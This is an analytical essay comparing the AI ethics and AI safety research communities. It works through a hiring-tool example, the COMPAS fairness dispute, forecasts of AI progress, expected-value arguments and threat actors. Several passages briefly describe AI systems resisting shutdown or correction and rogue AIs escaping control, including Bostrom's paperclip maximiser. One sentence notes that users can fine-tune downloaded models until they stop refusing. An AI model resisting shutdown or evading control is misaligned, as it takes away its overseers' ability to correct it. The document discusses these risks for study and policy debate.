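Harris's two examples in London each involved a particular man, a faulty algorithm and an institution that trusted it. The delegates at Bletchley Park mostly discussed what frontier models might do to anyone. The two communities' research differs similarly. Ethics researchers typically study how the errors of a system already in use at some institution fall on particular groups, while safety researchers typically test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, then work out what that could mean for everyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, for example, that worry about people who cannot challenge an automated decision appeared mostly in ethics papers, and worry about agents that improve themselves mostly in safety papers.

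### One hiring tool, two tests

Suppose the hiring tool runs on a language model that the employer rents from a developer. The tool selects 100 of the 200 men who apply and 60 of the 200 women. It therefore selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so the rate for women is 0.6 times the rate for men.

US employment law has a benchmark for this ratio, the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Four-fifths of 50% is 40%, so the tool would have had to select 80 women to meet the benchmark, 20 more than it did.

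The guidelines allow for small numbers. An employer who picked 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women would also have a ratio of 0.6, but picking two more women would have closed the gap. With 400 applicants, chance is a poor explanation, because a tool equally likely to pick a man or a woman would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

A low ratio is only the start of a legal inquiry. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, rejected applicants must show that the tool causes the gap. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if the employer refuses an equally effective method with a smaller gap. These questions depend on the employer's job, cut-off score and alternatives, which the model's developer may know nothing about. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how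 these requirements apply to hiring software that uses AI.

Not everyone accepts that an unequal ratio is evidence of wrongdoing. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring process favours one group or another, so employers who fear lawsuits will start choosing people by race. It would count unequal results only where they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The guidelines were still in force at the time, but the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of them.

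*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. The hiring tool is a good example, because nobody wrote a rule against women and so the evidence would not show anyone's intentions.

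Suppose a testing team examines the same language model for dangerous capabilities. The team might give it 50 hacking exercises and check whether its advice helps novices complete laboratory steps that matter for making a biological weapon. To use invented numbers, the team might report that the model solved 18 of the 50 exercises, a professional solved 31, and novices did no better with the model than with a search engine. The team would compare these results with a threshold above which the developer had promised extra safeguards. It would not examine the model's effects on women, applicants or the employer.

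Neither result can be inferred from the other. The ratio of 0.6 depends on the model and on this employer's instructions, applicants and cut-off. Another employer could rent the same model and get 0.95, while the hacking score stayed at 18 out of 50. A spreadsheet formula that deducts points for career breaks could also produce 0.6, though it has no ability to hack. Training the model to refuse hacking requests would not get any rejected woman an interview.

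The same mismatch appears in policy documents. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. Under the Blueprint, safety meant keeping risks acceptable in ordinary use, including the risk of discrimination, while under SB 1047 it mainly meant preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang points out that a model could be safe under either definition and unsafe under the other.

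### Everyone, or someone in particular

Wang thinks critics such as Harris were really asking "safety for whom?" People who worry about extinction usually answer "humanity", and may find the question irrelevant when everyone's life is at stake. Feminist critics distrust that answer because a statement about people in general can leave out how their situations differ. For example, the hiring tool selected 160 of 400 applicants, or 40%, and that overall rate doesn't show that anything went wrong.

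The safety community's answer seems right for extinction, because a danger that kills everyone also kills every marginalised group. It works less well for smaller catastrophes. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would most harm people who could not travel to another one, so an estimate of total deaths would leave out who was harmed most, which an ethics researcher would want to know.

Counting by group can also miss harm, because it detects unequal treatment and a system can treat everyone equally badly. For example, an employer who chose 160 applicants by lottery would probably pass the four-fifths rule easily, but the lottery would be useless for finding good staff and would waste the efforts of the best-qualified men and women alike.

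### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

Comparing selection rates makes some sense for jobs but little for predicting crime, where groups may have different rates of rearrest. The best-known dispute about how to compare errors, rather than selection rates, concerns COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe sold to American courts.

For a 2016 report, ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to get the COMPAS risk scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or above as "higher risk".

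| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

The scandal was about the second row. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The third row shows the opposite error, a lower-risk score for someone who was arrested again, and it was more common among white defendants. The score was therefore too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones.

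Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong standard, and pointed to the kind of figure in the last row. A judge sees only the score and wants to know what it predicts. A higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls predictive parity. Other researchers, Flores and colleagues, defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica answered that judges are the customers, and that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

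Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score that satisfies Northpointe's standard must fail ProPublica's. The proof is one equation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, *FNR* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and *FPR* is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

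Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. It flags 70% of those who go on to reoffend, and it is right about 70% of the people it flags.

- In the first group 500 people reoffend. The tool catches 350 of them, and to be right 70% of the time it must flag 500 people in all. The other 150 are false alarms among 500 non-reoffenders, a rate of 30%.
- In the second group 300 people reoffend. The tool catches 210 and flags 300. The 90 false alarms fall among 700 non-reoffenders, a rate of 13%.

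The designers could cut the first group's false alarm rate to 13% and still be right about 70% of the people they flag. But the tool would then flag only 150 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores in general. It sets three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for both groups' reoffenders, and the same average score for both groups' non-reoffenders. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also covers human judgement, so a county would face the same problem if judges estimated the risk instead of software.

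The choice of standard can affect how long people spend in custody. Chouldechova worked out what happens if a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label added twelve months in custody, ProPublica's error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in building the two-year sample raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

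A harder problem is that the reporters counted arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the police. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who had raised this possibility about another risk score. Finding out whether this happened requires studying the police and the courts, because both mathematical proofs take the base rates as given.

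The institution's choice of test also mattered. Among people with a high score, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so the same label overstated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some people dismiss ethics research as concerned with "non-technical" problems. These proofs are good evidence against that view, since they are as exact as anything in the safety literature and came out of an argument about how a Florida county was treating defendants.

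### What counts as evidence

ProPublica could count errors because the county was already using the score. The ethics community usually relies on this kind of evidence, which includes documented cases, the figures behind them and testimony from the people affected. Testimony can fill gaps in the records. For example, an employer's database may show only that an applicant scored badly, while the applicant knows that the software misread ten years of experience.

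The main weakness of this evidence is that it arrives late. Broward County scored its defendants in 2013 and 2014, and the public learned about the error rates in 2016. A government that acted only on documented harm would not try to prevent an AI catastrophe until one had happened, and if that catastrophe caused human extinction, nobody would be left to document it.

Ethics researchers can reply that their evidence also supports predictions. For example, Chouldechova's equation implies, before a court adopts a new risk score, that the score will make unequal errors between groups if it has predictive parity and the groups' base rates differ. This reply is strong for harms that resemble earlier ones, but it does little for a harm with no precedent, such as an AI system that its operators cannot switch off.

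Safety researchers usually start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a disaster could happen, and test whether an AI model could carry out particular steps. The drug-discovery experiment hurt nobody, but it showed that software could now do one step in making a chemical weapon. It did not show whether someone could manufacture, store and release the substance.

Critics object that nobody can check a threat model against the disaster it describes until that disaster happens, so a bad model may last for years. Whoever writes the model also decides which disasters deserve a test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics papers that object more specifically that worry about loss of control assumes abilities deployed systems often lack.

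That last complaint was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now, because AI systems have since become much more capable. The general objection also has a decent answer. Engineers crash-test cars instead of waiting for real accidents. Researchers can also test individual steps in a threat model. If an AI model cannot solve the hacking exercises, a scenario that depends on its hacking is implausible for now.

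Such a test still cannot show how likely anyone is to complete every step, and much of the argument over existential risk depends on multiplying such a probability by enormous stakes. The ethics community's evidence about the hiring tool is plainly better, since the employer's records contain the answer. A tested threat model is weak evidence about a disaster that has never happened, but it is hard to see what could replace it.

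### Two lists of harms

The contrast is also visible in how each community classifies harm. Shelby and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) reviews computing research and sorts harms by their effect on people. There are five classes:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping
- allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some groups
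- interpersonal harms, such as harassment and loss of privacy
- social system harms, such as damage to politics or the environment

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) sort catastrophic risks by cause instead. Their four classes are malicious use, an AI race between companies or armies, organisational failures such as accidents and poor safety culture, and rogue AIs that escape control. The table classifies some examples under both schemes.

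| Example | Sociotechnical harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool selects fewer women | Allocative | No class |
| Speech software fails on some accents | Quality of service | No class |
| Fake sexual images of an ex-partner | Interpersonal | No class |
| Mass propaganda by AI | Social system | Malicious use |
| Automation puts millions out of work | Social system | AI race |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | No clear class | Malicious use |
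| Developer accidentally leaks a dangerous model | No class | Organisational failure |
| AI agent resists shutdown | No class | Rogue AI |

Each list omits the harms that the other covers in most detail. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since a survey of catastrophes has no reason to cover speech software. Shelby and colleagues relied on what computing researchers had already studied. They found the most agreement and the deepest work on representational and allocative harms, and they acknowledge that the literature probably understates the range of possible harms.

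Both lists include propaganda and unemployment, where harm reaches a whole society through many ordinary decisions, but they sort these harms differently. Someone who starts from effects will ask who lost their job and what they are owed, while someone who starts from causes will ask why companies felt they had to automate so fast.

### Sociotechnical safety

One way to join the two approaches is to study a powerful model and its surroundings together. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, proposed this in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, July 2023). They complained that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They argued that technical work alone could not address the critical questions,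 and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers.

Researchers taking a sociotechnical approach to the hacking test would ask who can get access to the model, which hospitals and water companies still run vulnerable software, and who would suffer if that software failed. The answers would help readers judge what harm the model could cause, which they can't do from the 18 solved exercises alone.

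The word "only" may be too strong, because an engineer cannot learn why an agent resists shutdown by studying a company's incentives. But whether anyone notices the resistance and has the authority to shut the agent down depends on the company.

Others quickly took up the proposal. Two weeks after Bletchley, a workshop at Stanford brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported that Lazar and other participants were planning more events to build a subfield. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later suggested research areas where the communities' aims overlap. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that the US standards agency NIST highlighted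 the approach in its AI risk management framework, and that safety engineers have long worked this way.

Recent calls for sociotechnical safety seem to have had a modest effect on published research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to discuss both fields' concerns without engaging with the disagreements between them. They suggest that the calls may explain this difference but have not led the fields to combine more deeply.

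Timing may be part of why the fields are hard to combine. Developers test a model before release, when they cannot yet study how an employer, court or hospital uses it. After release, thousands of institutions may use it in ways the developers never see. Papers that combine the fields often avoid this problem by working on the model's values. They apply a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences the model should learn.

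## Is the disagreement about when the harm comes?

The timing of harm does not seem to be the main dispute between the ethics and safety communities. If it were, their quarrel should have eased as forecasts of advanced AI moved much closer after 2016, but it got worse. People still usually describe the split in terms of dates, with the ethics community worried about harm happening now and the safety community about harm that may happen later. This is why many writers call their concerns "near-term" and "long-term", and Baum's terms "presentists" and "futurists" draw the same distinction.

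### Four questions behind two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the two labels mix up four separate questions about an issue:

- Does it come from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones? (capabilities)
- Do its effects on society come soon or reach far into the future? (impacts)
- Do researchers understand it well, or do they have to speculate? (certainty)
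- Is it a harm of ordinary size or an extremely large one? (extremity)

The stereotypical near-term issue gets the first answer every time, and the stereotypical long-term issue gets the second. Many real and hypothetical issues get a mix of the two.

| Issue | AI system | When it does harm | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools keep women out of a profession | Today's | Now and for decades | Fairly high | Moderate |
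| Criminals design a nerve agent with drug-discovery software | Today's | Possibly soon | Low | Very large |
| AI propaganda sways an election | Today's | Now | Low | Unknown |
| Household robots break vases in 2045 | More advanced | Decades away | Fairly high | Small |

A woman who misses out on a first job at 25 may earn less for forty years and retire on a smaller pension. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and they think researchers may neglect such questions because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" covers them. The nerve agent is the opposite case, a catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on superintelligent AI, since the researchers who ran the drug-discovery experiment used existing software.

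Arguing about dates can also hide the real disagreement. In 2016, Oren Etzioni dismissed worry about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon, but Nick Bostrom had not claimed that it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng made a similar complaint when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars and asked how anybody could "productively worry" about it now.

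Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the divide comes mostly from a tension between prioritizing problems that may be extreme and prioritizing problems that are well understood. This fits the disagreement better than a difference over timing does. An ethics researcher who calls extinction "speculative" is objecting to the evidence, and would presumably still object if someone moved the forecast from 2050 to 2030 without new evidence.

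### How the forecasts moved

In 2016 it was normal to put advanced AI decades away, and the field's history of promising too much was a good reason to be careful. In a study for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, Muehlhauser (2016) examined old forecasts, partly because people argued that past hype should affect expectations about the future.

That caution has since misled many people. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

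*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites that survey and scores 18 months of other forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

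Todd co-founded the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, so this verdict suits Todd's own side. "Almost everyone" is also too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% against a result of 40.7%. That group clearly underestimated progress only on a hacking benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Todd also agrees that forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. Test scores can rise very quickly while most workplaces stay much the same, and many ethics researchers study workplaces.

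The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They thought that was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

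In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best team in the world. In August, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

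They changed their minds because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by then. A surprise of that size is a reason to worry sooner, but it also suggests the model may be wrong about other things.

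Other forecasters expect much later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence in spring 2026. The panel defined this as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Definitions explain only part of the gap. An AI could be superb at AI research and mediocre at law, but Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is a higher standard of ability than LEAP's.

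People who work on AI safety disagree among themselves too. In an earlier post, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, estimated about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, but warned that society was "massively underpreparing" for it.

Short forecasts have spread well beyond web forums. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a story on the military news site Defense One, has a headline reporting that experts say superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. For a safety researcher who believes this, loss of control is a danger to people now alive and governments now in office, so calling it "long-term" makes no sense. Many ethics researchers think the forecast is wrong, so the two sides still disagree about dates, but only because they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

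### Eight billion times one per cent

Safety researchers often justify putting a rare disaster first with a short calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and about eight billion people are alive:

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

The result, 80 million, is the expected number of deaths. It is an average, weighted by probability, of two possible outcomes: nobody dies or everybody does. Insurers use the same method to price fire insurance.

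Now compare this with an invented present harm that is certain to kill 100,000 people.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8 times as many |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | The same |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Less than a tenth as many |

Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 and someone who thinks it is 1 in a million will rank near-term harms and catastrophic risk in opposite orders, even if they have the same moral values.

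A problem can also be large without a grant being able to do much about it. A project that lowered the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation. But if nobody knows how to lower it at all, the 80 million expected deaths are no reason to spend money. This is Ng's complaint, and it has weakened as researchers have gained powerful models to experiment on.

### Does the one per cent mean anything?

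*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more ordinary example of the same calculation. If a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital could check that 1% by reviewing a few thousand consultations. Nobody can check a 1% estimate of extinction risk that way, and the figure expresses how confident somebody feels. Kasirzadeh points out that the data behind such estimates may be scarce or unreliable when the danger is unprecedented.

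People are also poor at judging their own confidence about AI. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers questions about AI's future and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, many gave ranges so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of the ranges. According to Bristow and colleagues, the ethics community's complaints about the safety community include its habit of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.

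The complaint is partly fair. An honest forecaster might be able to say only that the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. Expected deaths would then be between 8,000 and 800 million, and the ranking in the table above changes within that range. But the lack of a good estimate undermines confident dismissal of the danger as much as confident alarm. A government still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and if it spends nothing on the danger, it is acting as though the chance were tiny.

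If any probability above zero counts, a person can invent a disaster terrible enough to outweigh every real one. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and many conclude that expected value is a bad guide when the probability is tiny. The objection does little to undermine the concern of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, which is higher than the chance of many things people insure against.

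### What different moral views recommend

Bristow and colleagues attribute part of the split to differing values. They describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, meaning that it aims to protect the interests of as many people as possible, and ethics research as prioritarian or egalitarian, meaning that it focuses on people who carry an unfair share of society's burdens.

A utilitarian would simply follow the table, which means switching to the present harm once the chance of extinction fell below 1 in 80,000. Prioritarians count a loss for more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. Suppose that all 100,000 victims of the present harm belong to the poorest tenth of humanity and that each of their deaths counts ten times. The present harm now scores 1 million. But extinction would kill the poorest tenth as well:

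$$800\text{ million} \times 10 + 7.2\text{ billion} = 15.2\text{ billion}$$

At a 1% chance, extinction scores 152 million, still far ahead. The break-even point rises from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 15,000. Values matter here, but much less than the probability of extinction, because even a strong preference for the worst off raises the break-even point only about fivefold, while the honest forecaster's range for the probability covers a factor of 100,000.

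Egalitarians care about the gaps between people, but they must care about other things too, since extinction would close every gap and no egalitarian would welcome it. Egalitarianism is more useful for asking who bears a risk and who profits from it. An AI company's shareholders would collect most of the gains from a risk that everyone else must share, so egalitarians have reason to worry about loss of control as well as hiring tools.

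On a rights-based view, the calculation itself is a mistake. A defendant kept in jail by a faulty score has suffered an injustice that no amount of good done elsewhere cancels. An employer could not excuse a discriminatory hiring tool by donating to research on extinction. But people also have a right not to be killed, and a company that believed its product had a 1% chance of killing everyone would be imposing that risk on eight billion people without their consent. Because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, a defender of rights has to say how much risk is too much, and that requires a probability.

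Longtermists also count the people who could live in the future. If a thousand times as many people as are alive today could one day exist, even a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives. Critics answer that a person who never exists loses nothing, or that we owe more to people alive now. This is a serious dispute in moral philosophy, but the argument about AI depends on it much less than it once did. If the chance is 1% and the danger is a few years away, the 80 million expected deaths are all deaths of living people, and caring about them requires no view about the far future. Refuting longtermism would leave most of the current case for worry intact. That case depends mainly on forecasts, so critics would do better to challenge those.

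### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

The discussion so far has treated the catastrophe as a single event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of existential risk and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The classic decisive story is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips gathers resources, stops people from switching it off and eventually turns everything into paperclips, including people. There is one cause, and nothing in society can push back. The accumulative story has many causes, and most of them are things the ethics community already studies. Kasirzadeh imagines it happening in 2040:

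1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda become so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals take over badly protected household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Democracies adopt the mass surveillance that dictatorships use. People stop speaking freely and trust their governments less.
4. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
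5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets collapse and riots follow.
6. Divisions that years of disinformation have deepened get in the way of restoring order, while faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications.
7. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

The fifth step is itself an enormous event, but the story is accumulative because a society with working institutions would probably have survived that event.

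On the decisive view, surveillance and job losses are separate from existential risk and much smaller. On the accumulative view they can be part of it, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to want them fixed. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, along with many local monitors that share data, much as financial regulators watch for a crisis building across banks.

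Ethics researchers might not welcome an argument that treats social harms as contributors to existential risk. A biased hiring tool is wrong whether or not it contributes to the collapse of civilisation, and many such tools will not. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when one region's outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble spreads, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for simulations and better monitoring. Until someone builds these,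 though, nobody can tell an ordinary bad year from step four.

The best objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that every feedback in Kasirzadeh's story makes matters worse. People whose jobs vanish and whose governments spy on them would organise, vote, strike or riot long before 2040, and some of that would slow the damage. American voters have already turned against data centres. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but the trend still goes down. Jedlička makes the same complaint about Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI gradually does the work in all of them, without the need for a hostile machine or sudden breakthrough.

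Resistance does not guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could itself cause severe social conflict before any such machine exists. That possibility makes the course of events harder to predict.

### Assessing a risk and arguing about its politics

People who doubt the forecasts and people who distrust the forecasters often both say that talk of extinction is a distraction. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, advise separating the question of how likely and how bad a danger is from the question of who gains when people discuss it. Sam Altman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement may have been good publicity for OpenAI, but that doesn't show whether an AI system could escape control.

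For the first question, they recommend a grid of likelihood against impact, which many companies already use. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Lifland and colleagues would rate runaway AI as much more likely, and many ethics researchers would say the likelihood was already too high, but both would at least be arguing about where the same risk belongs on the grid.

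A risk's place on the grid does not determine how to respond to it. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, and it should match its effort to the danger. Sætra and Danaher compare the situation to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive in its present form. A competent board would plan for both. That requires enough money and attention for both, and Sætra and Danaher say the two sides could argue openly about whether there is enough.

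They expect some critics to refuse. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harm, and some scholars think any supposedly objective ranking of risks is already political. These critics have a point, because Sætra and Danaher's grid measures impact on society as a whole. A harm that ruins the lives of a small group gets a low score if everyone else is unaffected, just as the hiring tool's overall selection rate of 40% hid its effect on women. A second grid for the people most exposed to each harm would fix part of this.

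## Whom or what does each side see as the danger?

Sætra and Danaher's grid leaves out who or what causes a harm, which people need to know to prevent it. The threat actor in an account of risk is the person, organisation or system it treats as the source of danger. For the ethics community, this is mostly the institutions that build or use AI, such as companies, employers, police forces and governments, while for the safety community it is mostly malicious users, rival states and the AI system itself.

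### Culprits and remedies

In their reply to the 2023 pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They also listed people who should have a say in decisions about AI, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. In each case the danger comes from a person or institution with power over these people. Better software would not necessarily help, because a government that used face recognition to enforce a dress code would enforce it more thoroughly if the software stopped making mistakes.

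The safety community usually starts from what an AI system could do and asks who might make it do that. Sometimes nobody does, because the system pursues a goal its developers never intended. The table lists the main threat actors and the remedies for each.

| Threat actor | What goes wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | They sell a discriminatory system or train it on other people's work without permission | Legal liability, disclosure of training data |
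| Employers, banks and courts | They rely on a faulty score | Discrimination law, a right to challenge decisions |
| Police and governments | They use AI to watch or punish people | Bans on particular uses |
| Malicious users | They get help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon | Limits on access, models that refuse dangerous requests |
| Rival states | They steal a model or race to build a more powerful one | Security at AI laboratories, chip export controls, treaties |
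| The AI system | It pursues the wrong goal and resists correction | Alignment research, monitoring, a halt to training |

Most of these remedies do little about actors other than the ones they target. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company but not a terrorist group. Protecting a model from theft does nothing about an employer who pays to use it. If alignment research succeeded completely, police who wanted to track protesters would have a more obedient system for doing so.

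Published lists of AI risks blame both people and AI systems. Researchers who built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of such lists, recorded whether each source presented a risk as caused by people or by AI, and as intended or unintended. The first version, released in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 lists. The sources attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, and presented 35% as intended and 37% as unintended. In both cases, the rest were unclear or fitted neither category. The database has more than doubled in size since then, so these shares may have changed.

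The counts show how authors describe risks, not where the danger comes from. One author might write that a hiring tool discriminates against women, and another that employers use a discriminatory hiring tool. The danger is the AI in the first sentence and people in the second, though both describe the same event. Gebru and colleagues would prefer the second, because they think talk of powerful machines "misattributes agency".

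### Restrictions on downloadable models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Other developers keep the weights private and rent out access.

Someone who fears malicious users has a good reason to want the most capable models kept private. A company that rents out access can refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, keep a record of it and close the account. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this. Users can also train their copies a little further until the model stops refusing. Rival states get the model too, and if the model itself turned out to be dangerous, nobody could switch off every copy.

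People who fear AI companies see the same restriction, though it is meant to stop terrorists, as a favour to those companies, because it would make researchers and hospitals more dependent on them. Suppose a university team wants to test whether a language model ranks women's CVs below men's. With a downloaded copy, the team can run the test on 100,000 CVs and repeat it on exactly the same model a year later. If the team has to rent access, the company can change the model between tests, raise the price or close the account. A hospital that can't run its own copy may have to send patients' data to the company.

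Views on publishing model weights only partly follow the divide between the two communities. People can use downloadable image generators to make sexual deepfakes of women they know, and no company can refuse the request, so an ethics researcher may want some restrictions too. Gebru and colleagues asked companies to disclose training data and model design, which a company can do without publishing the weights.

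Whether a restriction is justified also depends on the model. If a model gives a would-be attacker no more help than a search engine, restricting it protects nobody and still inconveniences the university team. If it could guide a novice through making a weapon, the inconvenience seems acceptable, especially if the law gives approved researchers access. But somebody has to judge how dangerous the model is, and the developer, who usually knows most about it, may also profit from keeping it private.

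### Field's survey of tools and agents

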